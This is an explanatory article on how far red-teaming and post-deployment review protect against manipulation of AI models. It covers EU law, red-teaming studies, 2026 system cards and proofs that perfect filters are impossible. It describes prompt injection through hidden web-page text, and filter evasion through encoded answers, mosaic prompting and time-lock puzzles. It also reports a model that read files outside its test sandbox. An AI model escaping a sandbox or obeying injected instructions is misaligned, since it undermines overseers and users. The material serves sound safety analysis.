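# Limits of red-teaming and post-deployment review as safeguards against manipulation of AI

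## What red-teaming and review after release are meant to do

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's consent, to find ways of making it misbehave. Post-deployment review means monitoring how people use a model after its release, reporting and investigating incidents, and correcting what went wrong. AI companies rely on both to protect against people who manipulate their models, whether to get help with a crime or to make an AI assistant act against its user's interests. European law requires both for the most capable models. Researchers, companies and officials disagree about how much protection they provide.

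### How developers protect a model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. A chat model uses this ability to hold a conversation. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service, so that it can take actions as well as answer. Because the text models learn from includes dangerous material, developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions.

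In refusal training, developers present a model with many harmful requests and adjust the model itself until it declines them. This gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule. The tendency holds well for requests that resemble the training examples and less predictably for others.

A guard is a filter outside the model that checks the model's input or output and can block it. Engineers call a trained guard a classifier. A stricter guard stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. These mistaken blocks, called false positives, are the main reason developers cannot make every guard as strict as possible.

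Developers also limit the tools an agent can use. An agent may be able to read a calendar but not delete entries, or may need a person's approval before it pays a bill. An action monitor is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and can stop dangerous ones. In usage monitoring, developers analyze logs and accounts to find misuse, usually after it has begun.

A recital (an explanatory paragraph) in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lists refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection among the ways to keep a system from producing abusive sexual imagery. Security engineers call this approach defence in depth. It combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But the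 extra safeguards add very little if the same trick defeats all three.

Most of these layers exist only when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and run a private copy without guards or logs. The developer cannot recall or patch those copies.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a bookshop's chatbot might be instructed never to reveal how a novel ends. If it refuses a customer who asks directly but gives the ending to another who claims to be checking the last chapter for misprints, the second customer has jailbroken it. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide class of harmful behaviour, though studies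 differ on how wide the class must be.

In a prompt injection, instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, turn the model against its user. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find the best guesthouse in a town. One guesthouse has hidden a line in its web page telling any AI reader to rank it first. The agent recommends that guesthouse, and the traveller may never find out why.

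Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. A developer can inspect and close the account of a user who jailbreaks the model, but a prompt injection may come from someone who has never used the model.

### Red-teaming and its three jobs

The term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran for the US military in the early 1960s. A red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. Governments later used the method to test their own assumptions as well as their defences. After the failures of the Yom Kippur War in 1973, Israel set up a unit to argue against the prevailing intelligence assessment.

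Computer security adopted a more literal form of the practice, in which a company hires people to break into its network, agrees with them in advance what is off limits, and receives a report on how they got in. Unlike in an ordinary penetration test, the defenders in a red-team exercise don't know that the attack is coming, so the exercise also tests whether they notice it. AI developers then borrowed the name for attempts to provoke harmful output or actions from a model, although practitioners disagree about which activities count as red-teaming.

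Developers now use red-teaming to find flaws, measure how hard a system is to break, and assure others that it is safe. Finding flaws is the least demanding of these, because one successful attack is enough to show that a flaw exists and let the developer start on a fix. Testers looking for flaws do best to try many different attacks, and they do not need to count the ones that fail.

Testers report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful tasks on which an attack works at least once. The two figures can differ greatly. If each attempt is independent and has a 2 per cent chance of working, a tester who makes fifty attempts at each task will succeed at least once on about 64 per cent of tasks. The result also depends on whether the attacks are static or adaptive. Static attacks come from a fixed list made before the defence existed,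 whereas an adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence, so a system can resist the static attacks and still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker.

Assurance is the most demanding use of red-teaming. A company presents its test results to customers, regulators or the public as evidence that a model is fit for release, and the United States government has tested some models before they came out. Because this use relies on what the testers did not find, a report of no successful attacks means little unless it also states how much time, skill and access they had.

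### What review adds

Post-deployment review also has several jobs. One is detecting manipulation, which relies on usage monitoring, user complaints, and reports from outside researchers, journalists or the police. Detection is difficult because most requests are innocent and careful attackers try to make theirs look innocent too.

Correction can mean retraining the model, tightening a guard, closing an account, disabling a tool or withdrawing the model. Someone has to notice the misuse, work out how the attacker got past the safeguards, build a fix, check that it does not block too many harmless requests, and deploy it. Until then, the original attacker and anyone else who has learned of the weakness can still exploit it.

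Review can also deter manipulation, because users who expect to lose their accounts or face prosecution have a reason not to try. This works only on people whom the developer can identify and who have something to lose. It does little to deter someone who can open a new account in a minute, and less to deter someone who hides instructions in a web page. A person running an open-weight model at home leaves no log for the developer to review.

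### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, makes both red-teaming and review after release legal duties. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include AI for sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement (Annex III) and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The Act has no separate category for AI agents, and the European Commission applies the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models to them.

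Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must red-team them. Providers are the companies that develop AI and put it on the market. A systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market through their reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. *Article 55* requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models.

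The article sets no pass mark and does not specify who must do the testing. *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's website, calls for evaluation above all before a model's first release. It allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a company may red-team its own model. It also lists post-market monitoring as one way for providers to keep managing the risks after release.

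The Act has fuller rules on review for high-risk systems. *Article 72*, as reprinted by Springlex, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Under *Article 73*, as published by the European Commission, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

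The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) presents these reports as an "early warning system" for authorities and a way to hold providers accountable. However, the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or serious damage to health or property, so a jailbreak that a researcher discovers and nobody exploits does not trigger Article 73.

The 2026 regulation added a narrower rule that addresses both prevention and correction. It bans marketing AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans marketing systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such output, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse.

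These duties start at different times. The dates in the table come from the 2026 regulation and from Eduverse's copy of the amended articles, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Duty | Who bears it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing and incident reporting (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In application since 2 August 2025; models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 |
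| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) and incident deadlines (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally in application since 2 August 2026, but probably without practical effect until 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Safeguards against abusive sexual imagery (Article 5) | Providers of systems that can generate it | In application since 2 December 2026 |

It is debatable whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply to high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, says they have bound providers of AI in many of the regulated products since August 2026. However, the 2026 regulation postponed the article that determines which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides on the proposal for that regulation,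 reasons that no system is high-risk until that article applies, so related duties elsewhere in the Act apply to no one. The slides use a different article as their example, but the same reasoning carries over to Articles 72 and 73 and fits the adopted text better than the tracker's reading. In any case, the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

For now, the firmest legal duties to red-team and report incidents apply to the largest general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments did not defer these duties, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

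### The claim and the opposing view

Critics argue that red-teaming and review after release, even together, cannot be relied on against a determined manipulator, because testing samples only some attacks and review takes place after harm can begin.

Testing covers only a sample of possible inputs because nobody can try them all. Models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token message can take about 10<sup>470</sup> forms. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many for any team to test, and real attacks can run over many messages or hide in documents and images. Review comes late because an attack can appear in the logs only after someone has tried it.

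In this claim, a determined manipulator is an attacker who has time and adapts, rather than a curious user who gives up after one refusal. Even if the two checks "cannot be relied on" against such an attacker, they may still stop most attacks and make the rest harder.

Red-teaming covers only a sample of possible attacks, and review after release can catch an attack only after it has begun. These limits do not by themselves make the safeguards inadequate. Testing a sample can be enough if the attacks that testers miss are rare and hard to find, and late review can be enough if the harm takes time. A developer that detects a fraud on its third day can prevent most of the losses from a scheme that needs weeks to pay off, but it cannot take back instructions for a weapon once a user has copied them. Much therefore depends on how fast capable attackers find what testers missed and how much damage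 they can do before anyone notices.

The opposing view rests on a comparison with ordinary software. Engineers have proved certain properties of some small programs, but nobody has proved a web browser or a phone's operating system safe. Attackers keep finding new holes in them, and people still use them for banking. The makers send out patches, watch for intrusions and pay researchers to report flaws, and this works well enough. On this view, insisting that an AI system resist every possible manipulation holds it to a standard that no other complex technology meets.

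European Union lawmakers took a similar approach to abusive imagery. Under the recital that lists the safeguards, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, with foreseeable circumvention taken into account. If someone circumvents the measures, the provider should take reasonable corrective steps.

It is unclear how far the comparison with software holds. An engineer can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and change them, but a jailbreak has no such location, so the developer retrains the model or tightens a guard and then has to check whether a reworded version still gets through. But a company that runs its own model has an advantage over most software makers. Every request passes through its computers, so it can record each attempt, and a fix reaches all users at once.

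## How red-teaming is carried out and reported

A developer that says it has red-teamed a model may have had a casual recruit test it for half an hour or specialists test it for six months. Researchers have tried to find out what such testing involves by reading published reports, interviewing testers and holding workshops.

### An early survey of the practice

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Five were companies' tests of their own models: Microsoft's of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, and Anthropic's of two versions of Claude. The sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The researchers also reviewed 104 papers and read the comments on red-teaming that companies, academics and members of the public had sent to NIST, the US standards agency. For each exercise, they asked who the testers were,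 what resources they had, which version of the model they attacked, which risks they looked for, what counted as success, and what happened afterwards.

The aims of red-teaming ranged from finding specific national security risks to finding "harmful" behaviour of any kind. Developers hoped a broad brief would lead testers to explore widely, but some testers who were short of time kept returning to whatever produced harmful output most easily.

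Some developers chose experts in fields such as law, healthcare or national security to red-team their models. Others recruited crowdworkers or conference visitors, or used one language model to attack another. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and could access the model only through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. Experts had looser limits and sometimes received a version without safeguards. In two cases, red-teaming went on for six or seven months before release. These conditions affect the results because a risk that takes days to probe can go untested when tasks last half an hour.

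Every exercise turned up harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led the developer to withhold its model. Developers published examples of the testers' findings in only three of the six cases, and in one of those they released a full set of 38,961 attacks. Nobody published the complete cost, and many accounts of the repairs gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the repairs had worked.

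The research literature had similar gaps. Some authors assumed an attacker who can only type messages, while others assumed one who can tamper with the training data. Companies' public responses to reported weaknesses were mostly muted. In a rare exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT after researchers got it to reveal its training data. The researchers published their paper 90 days after first telling the company, and OpenAI made the change only after publication.

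Feffer and colleagues also complain that 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with "dissentive" risks, meaning those where people disagree about what is harmful. Only 19 dealt solely with risks everyone wants to avoid, such as leaks of private data. This complaint is weaker than it looks because the dissentive group covers much of what a jailbreaker might want. It includes instructions for building bombs, on the grounds that some people find such answers acceptable in context.

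They conclude that red-teaming is valuable but that presenting it as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", a term for measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They propose a list of questions for organizers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Their evidence comes from what companies chose to publish about models that are now several generations old, so it describes past practice better than current practice.

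### Proposals for better testing

In December 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI testing for academics, officials and people from industry. The participants acknowledged that red-teaming had no established best practices. In its account of the workshop, CSET (2025) warns that people often take red-teaming as a guarantee of safety, although its results are only "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions".

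CSET proposes that testers attack a model both with and without its safeguards, to see how much the safeguards contribute. Testers could also compare successive versions of a model by counting the edits between a prompt that defeats one version and a prompt that defeats the next. CSET suggests that NIST publish a list of good practices, and it considers making developers liable for harm to give them more reason to test thoroughly. It concedes that the harm is hard to quantify and that liability would not necessarily make companies more open.

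Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI companies have adopted the attacking part of red-teaming and neglected its original purpose of challenging an organization's assumptions. They want red teams to follow a system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During maintenance, it would check whether false alarms have taught staff to ignore the monitoring system. Their six recommendations include shared channels for reporting flaws, since a weakness in one model may exist in others, and legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith. They do not test this framework, and they acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate and that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI.

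Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and model evaluations, argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that researchers should attack whole products as real attackers would. Testers need each product's own rules to know what counts as a breach, because a writing assistant for novelists may reasonably discuss crimes that a children's maths tutor should not. The researchers also recommend that testers favour long conversations over single messages and not assume unlimited attempts against a company that can ban them. Testers should try safeguards separately as well as together, to check that they do not all miss the same attacks.

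Wang and colleagues propose that red teams attack the post-deployment monitoring system as well as the model, by trying to complete a harmful task unnoticed. In their view, a company can prevent most harm even when its safeguards fail, if the harm builds up over many requests and the company quickly detects the misuse, bans the user and patches the weakness.

All these proposals extend testing beyond the model alone, but they differ on how open-ended it should be. Wang and colleagues want specific goals with a clear measure of success, whereas Majumdar and colleagues warn against turning red-teaming into a hunt for clever ways to break things. Views also differ on whether red-teaming should include repair. CSET holds that red-teaming only attempts to measure security and does not improve it, while Majumdar and colleagues regard an exercise that does not lead to fixes as a mere performance.

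Researchers also disagree about which harms matter. Wang and colleagues would put realistic misuse ahead of "abstract social biases". Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of attack prompts, object in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that the field's focus on malicious attackers leaves out harm to ordinary users, such as speakers of minority dialects. Wang and colleagues' priorities are more relevant to protection against deliberate manipulation. The interviews also support one of their criticisms, since 19 of the 22 people worked on single-message attacks.

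### Red-teaming as a heuristic

Red-teaming relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often work but come with no guarantee. Testers choose what to try next based on experience, hunches and what worked before. They don't know how many attacks are possible, so they cannot work out what share they have tried.

The people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed knew about this problem. One named coverage as one of the most important aims of red-teaming, and several tried to vary their prompts, because a thousand prompts that differ by a few words test little more than one does. This helps, but it doesn't reveal methods that nobody on the team has thought of. When testers draw inputs at random from a known population, statisticians can put an upper limit on how often rare failures occur, but red-teamers choose their inputs by judgement.

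Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so companies' own teams may search differently. *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, supports this, describing academic red-teaming as more systematic and industry red-teaming as subject to tighter operational constraints.

The wording of red-teaming instructions also affects what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some left "harmful" undefined, while others set out detailed categories.

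The researchers then ran an experiment in which a language model rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises into 45 versions, which named different harms at different levels of detail. The same attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers launched these against five open-weight models. Another model judged whether each reply gave usable harmful help.

Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1 per cent) than when they did not (18.7 per cent). Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). On GLM-5.2, one of the more heavily guarded models, attacks succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when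 the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3 per cent when they named one specific physical harm.

The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the type of harm. The researchers did not vary these features independently, so other differences between the five original texts may explain part of the effect. The testers were also programs rather than people, though the main patterns held when a stronger commercial model carried out the attacks. The 2026 study gives a practical reason to be cautious about reports that find few harms. As Feffer and colleagues point out, a low count can reflect the instructions as well as the model.

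### What developers reported in 2026

Most public information about companies' red-teaming comes from system cards, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as descriptions of an AI system's properties and risks. Developers usually publish one with each major model. For example, according to Anthropic's summary, its card for Claude Fable 5 covers attacks on the model's cyber safeguards by staff and outsiders.

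The table compares prominent statements about testing from three developers. The OpenAI entries come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the card for the preceding model, GPT-5.6, which describes OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks. The other entries come from Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, published in February. The longer cards describe further tests that are not in the table.

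| | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers and time | Human experts, outside testers and attacking models; over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for GPT-5.6 | An external partner | Automated evaluations during development |
| Access | In Astra's jailbreak tests, the model without its production safeguards | A sandbox (a closed test environment) | Internal |
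| What they found | Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6; higher resistance in Astra | The model exploited a flaw in the sandbox to read files outside it | Rises and falls in safety scores |
| Response | Reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and retest | Rated the incident as low severity and disclosed it | The scores record changes, not repairs |
| What the results leave open | What share of possible attacks the search covered | What a longer or different test would have found | How the model holds up against human attackers |

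The entries are hard to compare because they describe different things. OpenAI's entries describe attacks on safeguards, while Anthropic's describes something the model did during a test, with no suggestion that a user had manipulated it. Google DeepMind says its listed results do not come from human evaluation or red-teaming, and refers readers to an earlier card for its approach. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups its safety tests under malicious use and loss of control, with separate assessments of dangerous capabilities.

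OpenAI's figure for computing time equals about 80 years of work by a single chip of the type it uses as its unit. But the figure measures effort, and a program can spend many hours on variations of one idea. Still, OpenAI says in a post about the development of Astra that it extended GPT-5.6's safeguards to cover universal jailbreaks found by the search.

The same post reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favour the newer model. According to the system card, one fixed set of jailbreaks consists of prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were likely to do badly on it. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had kept out of Astra's training.

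OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several messages. The model passes these tests only if it withholds harmful help in all of a given number of attempts, a measure that reflects persistent attacks better than an average refusal rate does. The jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that protect the released product, so they do not measure how often an attack on that product would succeed.

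Red-teamers can be given much more access than ordinary users have. For an earlier round of tests, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could probe others one at a time. Ordinary users may find it harder to discover the jailbreaks that testers find under these conditions, but the testers can also find weaknesses that another layer of defence would have hidden.

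### What published documents can reveal

Studies of documents are useful for finding gaps in reporting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' published safety policies. One developer described a strong network of external testers but received 10 per cent for open-ended red-teaming by outsiders, because it had not clearly committed to using those testers to identify new kinds of risk. The grade measures what the company promised in writing, and its testers may do more or less than that.

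Gaps in reporting can have more than one explanation. In 2025 Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and without detailed red-teaming results. Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, as saying this suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests. He also raised the possibility that Google had finished them and was withholding the results until the model reached all users.

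Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, since a full description of a jailbreak can help attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the "transparency-security trade-off". The trade-off applies much less to basic facts such as the number of testers, their hours and their access. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard form for these facts. Developers would state whether red-teaming took place, whether it continued after release, whether the testers were employees or outsiders, which methods they tried, and which findings the developer acted on.

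A completed form would make exercises easier to compare, but reviewers could not tell from the form alone how secure a model is. A company can document its testing carefully and still release a model that breaks easily, and robust models may also come from secretive companies.

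## What can be proved about perfect filters

Red-teamers learn only about the filters they attack, however long they search, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible filter. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have published proofs that perfect filters for language models are impossible. Each proof depends on its own assumptions about the model, the filter and the attacker, and some support much weaker conclusions than the researchers draw from them.

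### When an exact guard exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) contains the broadest of these results. It describes a language model as a generator, a program that turns a prompt and a random seed (the source of its random choices) into a string of text. A generator is "full" if, for every finite string, some prompt and seed make it produce that string. A policy is the set of strings the model must not output. The paper assumes that a guard sees both the prompt and the output and always reaches a verdict.

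A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking everything, and permissiveness alone by passing everything. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact guard for a full generator exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine, for every string, whether the policy forbids it.

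Some questions have no such algorithm. The best known is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it and waiting, but a program that is still running after a year may stop tomorrow or never. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares this to waiting for a kettle to boil, where you can confirm that it boils but can never confirm that it won't.

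Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. If the prediction is "stops", the program loops for ever, and if the prediction is "runs for ever", it stops. Either way, the prediction is wrong, so the algorithm cannot be correct for every program.

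The halting problem matters for guards because language models write programs. Suppose a policy forbids any program that would delete a user's files. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Computers have found none below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but the conjecture was still unproved when Pérez-Acle published the example in November 2026. A guard could not be sure of judging this one program correctly without settling the conjecture. To judge every program correctly, it would have to solve the halting problem, since anyone can write a program that runs some other computation and deletes the files only if that computation stops.

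If the generator is full, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. When the policy is decidable, the guard can run the deciding algorithm on each output, which makes it exact. Conversely, someone with an exact guard can check whether the policy forbids a particular string. They run the generator on every combination of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it produces the string, which must happen because the generator is full. They then run the guard on that prompt and string to get the answer. This works for any string, so the policy is decidable.

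If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could make a guard with only finitely many mistakes exact by adding a list of corrections. A sound guard therefore blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive guard passes infinitely many forbidden ones. This is also true when the guard is a second language model, because a language model is a computer program.

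Whether an exact guard is possible therefore depends on how the policy defines what it forbids. The table lists the cases that Amer and colleagues work out for a generator with no limit on output length.

| What the policy forbids | Can a guard be exact? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | The guard only has to scan the text |
| Every false statement of arithmetic, and no true one | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem: no program can list all the true statements |
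| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No | The guard would have to solve the halting problem |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within a set number of steps | Yes | The guard can run the program for that many steps |
| Messages that would lead a perfectly obedient reader, with unlimited time and memory, to a harmful action | No | Such a reader can carry out any program |

The obedient reader in the last row is an idealization. Amer and colleagues warn that the result is not a theorem about persuading people, who do not follow instructions exactly or without limit.

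They also prove, in a result that bears on red-teaming, that if a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can tell from the code of every guard whether it is sound. This holds even for a policy that bans a single word. A guard can run an unrelated computation for as many steps as the output has characters, and block the output unless the computation stops in that time. If the computation never stops, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If it does stop, the guard passes every sufficiently long output, including some with the banned word. An algorithm that could always tell the two cases apart would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Engineers can still prove particular guards sound, but no automatic test can replace human judgement for all of them.

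The main theorem does not apply to a model with a maximum output length, because such a model can produce only finitely many strings. In principle, a table with a verdict for each string would then be an exact guard. But if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit.

### Watching actions instead of text

An action monitor can succeed where a guard cannot, because it does not have to predict what a program will do. For example, a program might search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and delete a file if it finds one. A guard that reads the program in advance has to determine whether the search will ever succeed. A monitor can let the search run indefinitely and intervene only if the program tries to delete the file.

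Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions the policy forbids. When the policy is a list of harmful actions, the algorithm checks whether the next action is on the list. The monitor then stops every harmful action and never interrupts a program that hasn't attempted one. This requires someone to specify the harmful actions in advance, and the monitor must be able to see and stop every action.

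The advantage disappears when an action's harm depends on its content. Sending an email is the same action whether the message contains a lunch invitation or a customer's medical history. To stop only the harmful emails, a monitor has to judge the text, and if the policy on text is undecidable, no monitor can be exact.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) illustrates the difference with an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. A daily limit on how much it pays each recipient is easy to enforce exactly, because the monitor only has to keep a running total. But enforcing a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires a judge to recognise personal data, and the judge can be wrong.

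Even a monitor that never makes a mistake cannot enforce some rules. Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the assistant proposes a payment, the monitor cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. It cannot take the money back later, and blocking the payment may interrupt an assistant that was about to comply. Ray proves that a monitor that acts before each step can exactly enforce only rules whose violation becomes definite at a particular step, and only if the monitor can detect that step.

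In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works for the company Mashin, is more pessimistic about monitors. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that extends the halting problem to other questions about behaviour. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property if the property depends only on what the program does and some programs have it while others don't. McCann argues that this also prevents a monitor from determining in general whether a program's next action will break a policy. That claim goes too far, because Rice's theorem concerns predictions from a program's code, whereas a monitor sees the action the program is about to take.

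McCann's own proposal depends on this distinction. Programs would submit each action as a structured request, and a checkpoint would examine the request instead of the program. The checkpoint is an action monitor of the kind that can be exact, so McCann disagrees with Amer and colleagues less than it first appears. Engineers have built several such systems for AI agents, and how well these work depends on how much of the harm the engineers can express as named actions.

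### Coded answers and harmless parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already applied Rice's theorem to models that write programs. They acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly cover real computers, which have limited memory and output, and looked for an obstacle that would remain under those limits.

The argument starts from the premise that a company that forbids instructions for tax fraud should also forbid an encrypted copy that the recipient can decrypt. It also assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes, and that the guard does not know which codes the user knows. For any permitted answer, such as a soup recipe, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer. The user might know that code, so the guard has to forbid the answer too. The only possible policies are therefore to forbid everything or to forbid nothing.

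This is consistent with the finding that an exact guard is possible when outputs are bounded, because the two papers define the policy differently. Amer and colleagues treat it as a fixed set of strings, while Glukhov and colleagues judge a string by what its reader can decode from it.

The assumption that any code will do is very strong. A code that turns one forbidden text into one soup recipe is little more than a table pairing the two, and a user who has the table already has the forbidden text. The practical danger comes from general codes that also work on texts the user has never seen. Simple ciphers of this kind tend to produce obvious gibberish, which a guard can block, although this inconveniences some legitimate users. Glukhov and colleagues also note that their strict result covers only guards that check the output alone. A guard that also checks the prompt may detect the request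 for a code, although the halting problem again prevents it from recognising every such request.

They describe another weakness, which they call mosaic prompting. A user asks for the harmless parts of a harmful whole in separate conversations and puts them together. A guard that examines each conversation separately may find nothing to block, however accurate it is. Amer and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis, so even a guard that is exact in their sense could fail to prevent one.

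An attacker who uses mosaic prompting must know which parts to request and how they fit together, and someone who knows that much may need little help. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the risk has to be assessed case by case. They conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, using tools such as access controls and user monitoring. Against mosaic prompting, monitoring has an advantage over a guard because it can connect requests that a user makes on different days.

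### Filters that are too slow

A filter can be exact in principle and still be too slow to use. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They assume a filter must be that fast because one as powerful as the model would need a lot of computing power and would itself have to be made safe.

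Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers devised in the 1990s for sending messages that nobody can read until later. The sender can make a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long calculation to solve it, and sharing the work among many computers does not help. In the best-known design, the solver must square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number. The sender can take a shortcut because they know the two primes whose product is that large number.

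In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The attacker takes a program that writes innocent prompts and replaces its random choices with these digits. The prompt it produces reads like any other, but its wording encodes the request. The researchers construct a model that recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

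The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would find reasonable. A more serious limitation is that the model is built specifically for the proof. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles. Two further versions of the theorem defeat much more powerful filters, but in both, the model uses a secret key to read the attacker's messages.

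Their theorem on output filters has a similar limitation. It holds even for filters that run longer than the model, but for this proof the researchers construct the standard of harm as well as the model. Under that standard, a text is harmful if solving the puzzle hidden in it would reveal a harmful message.

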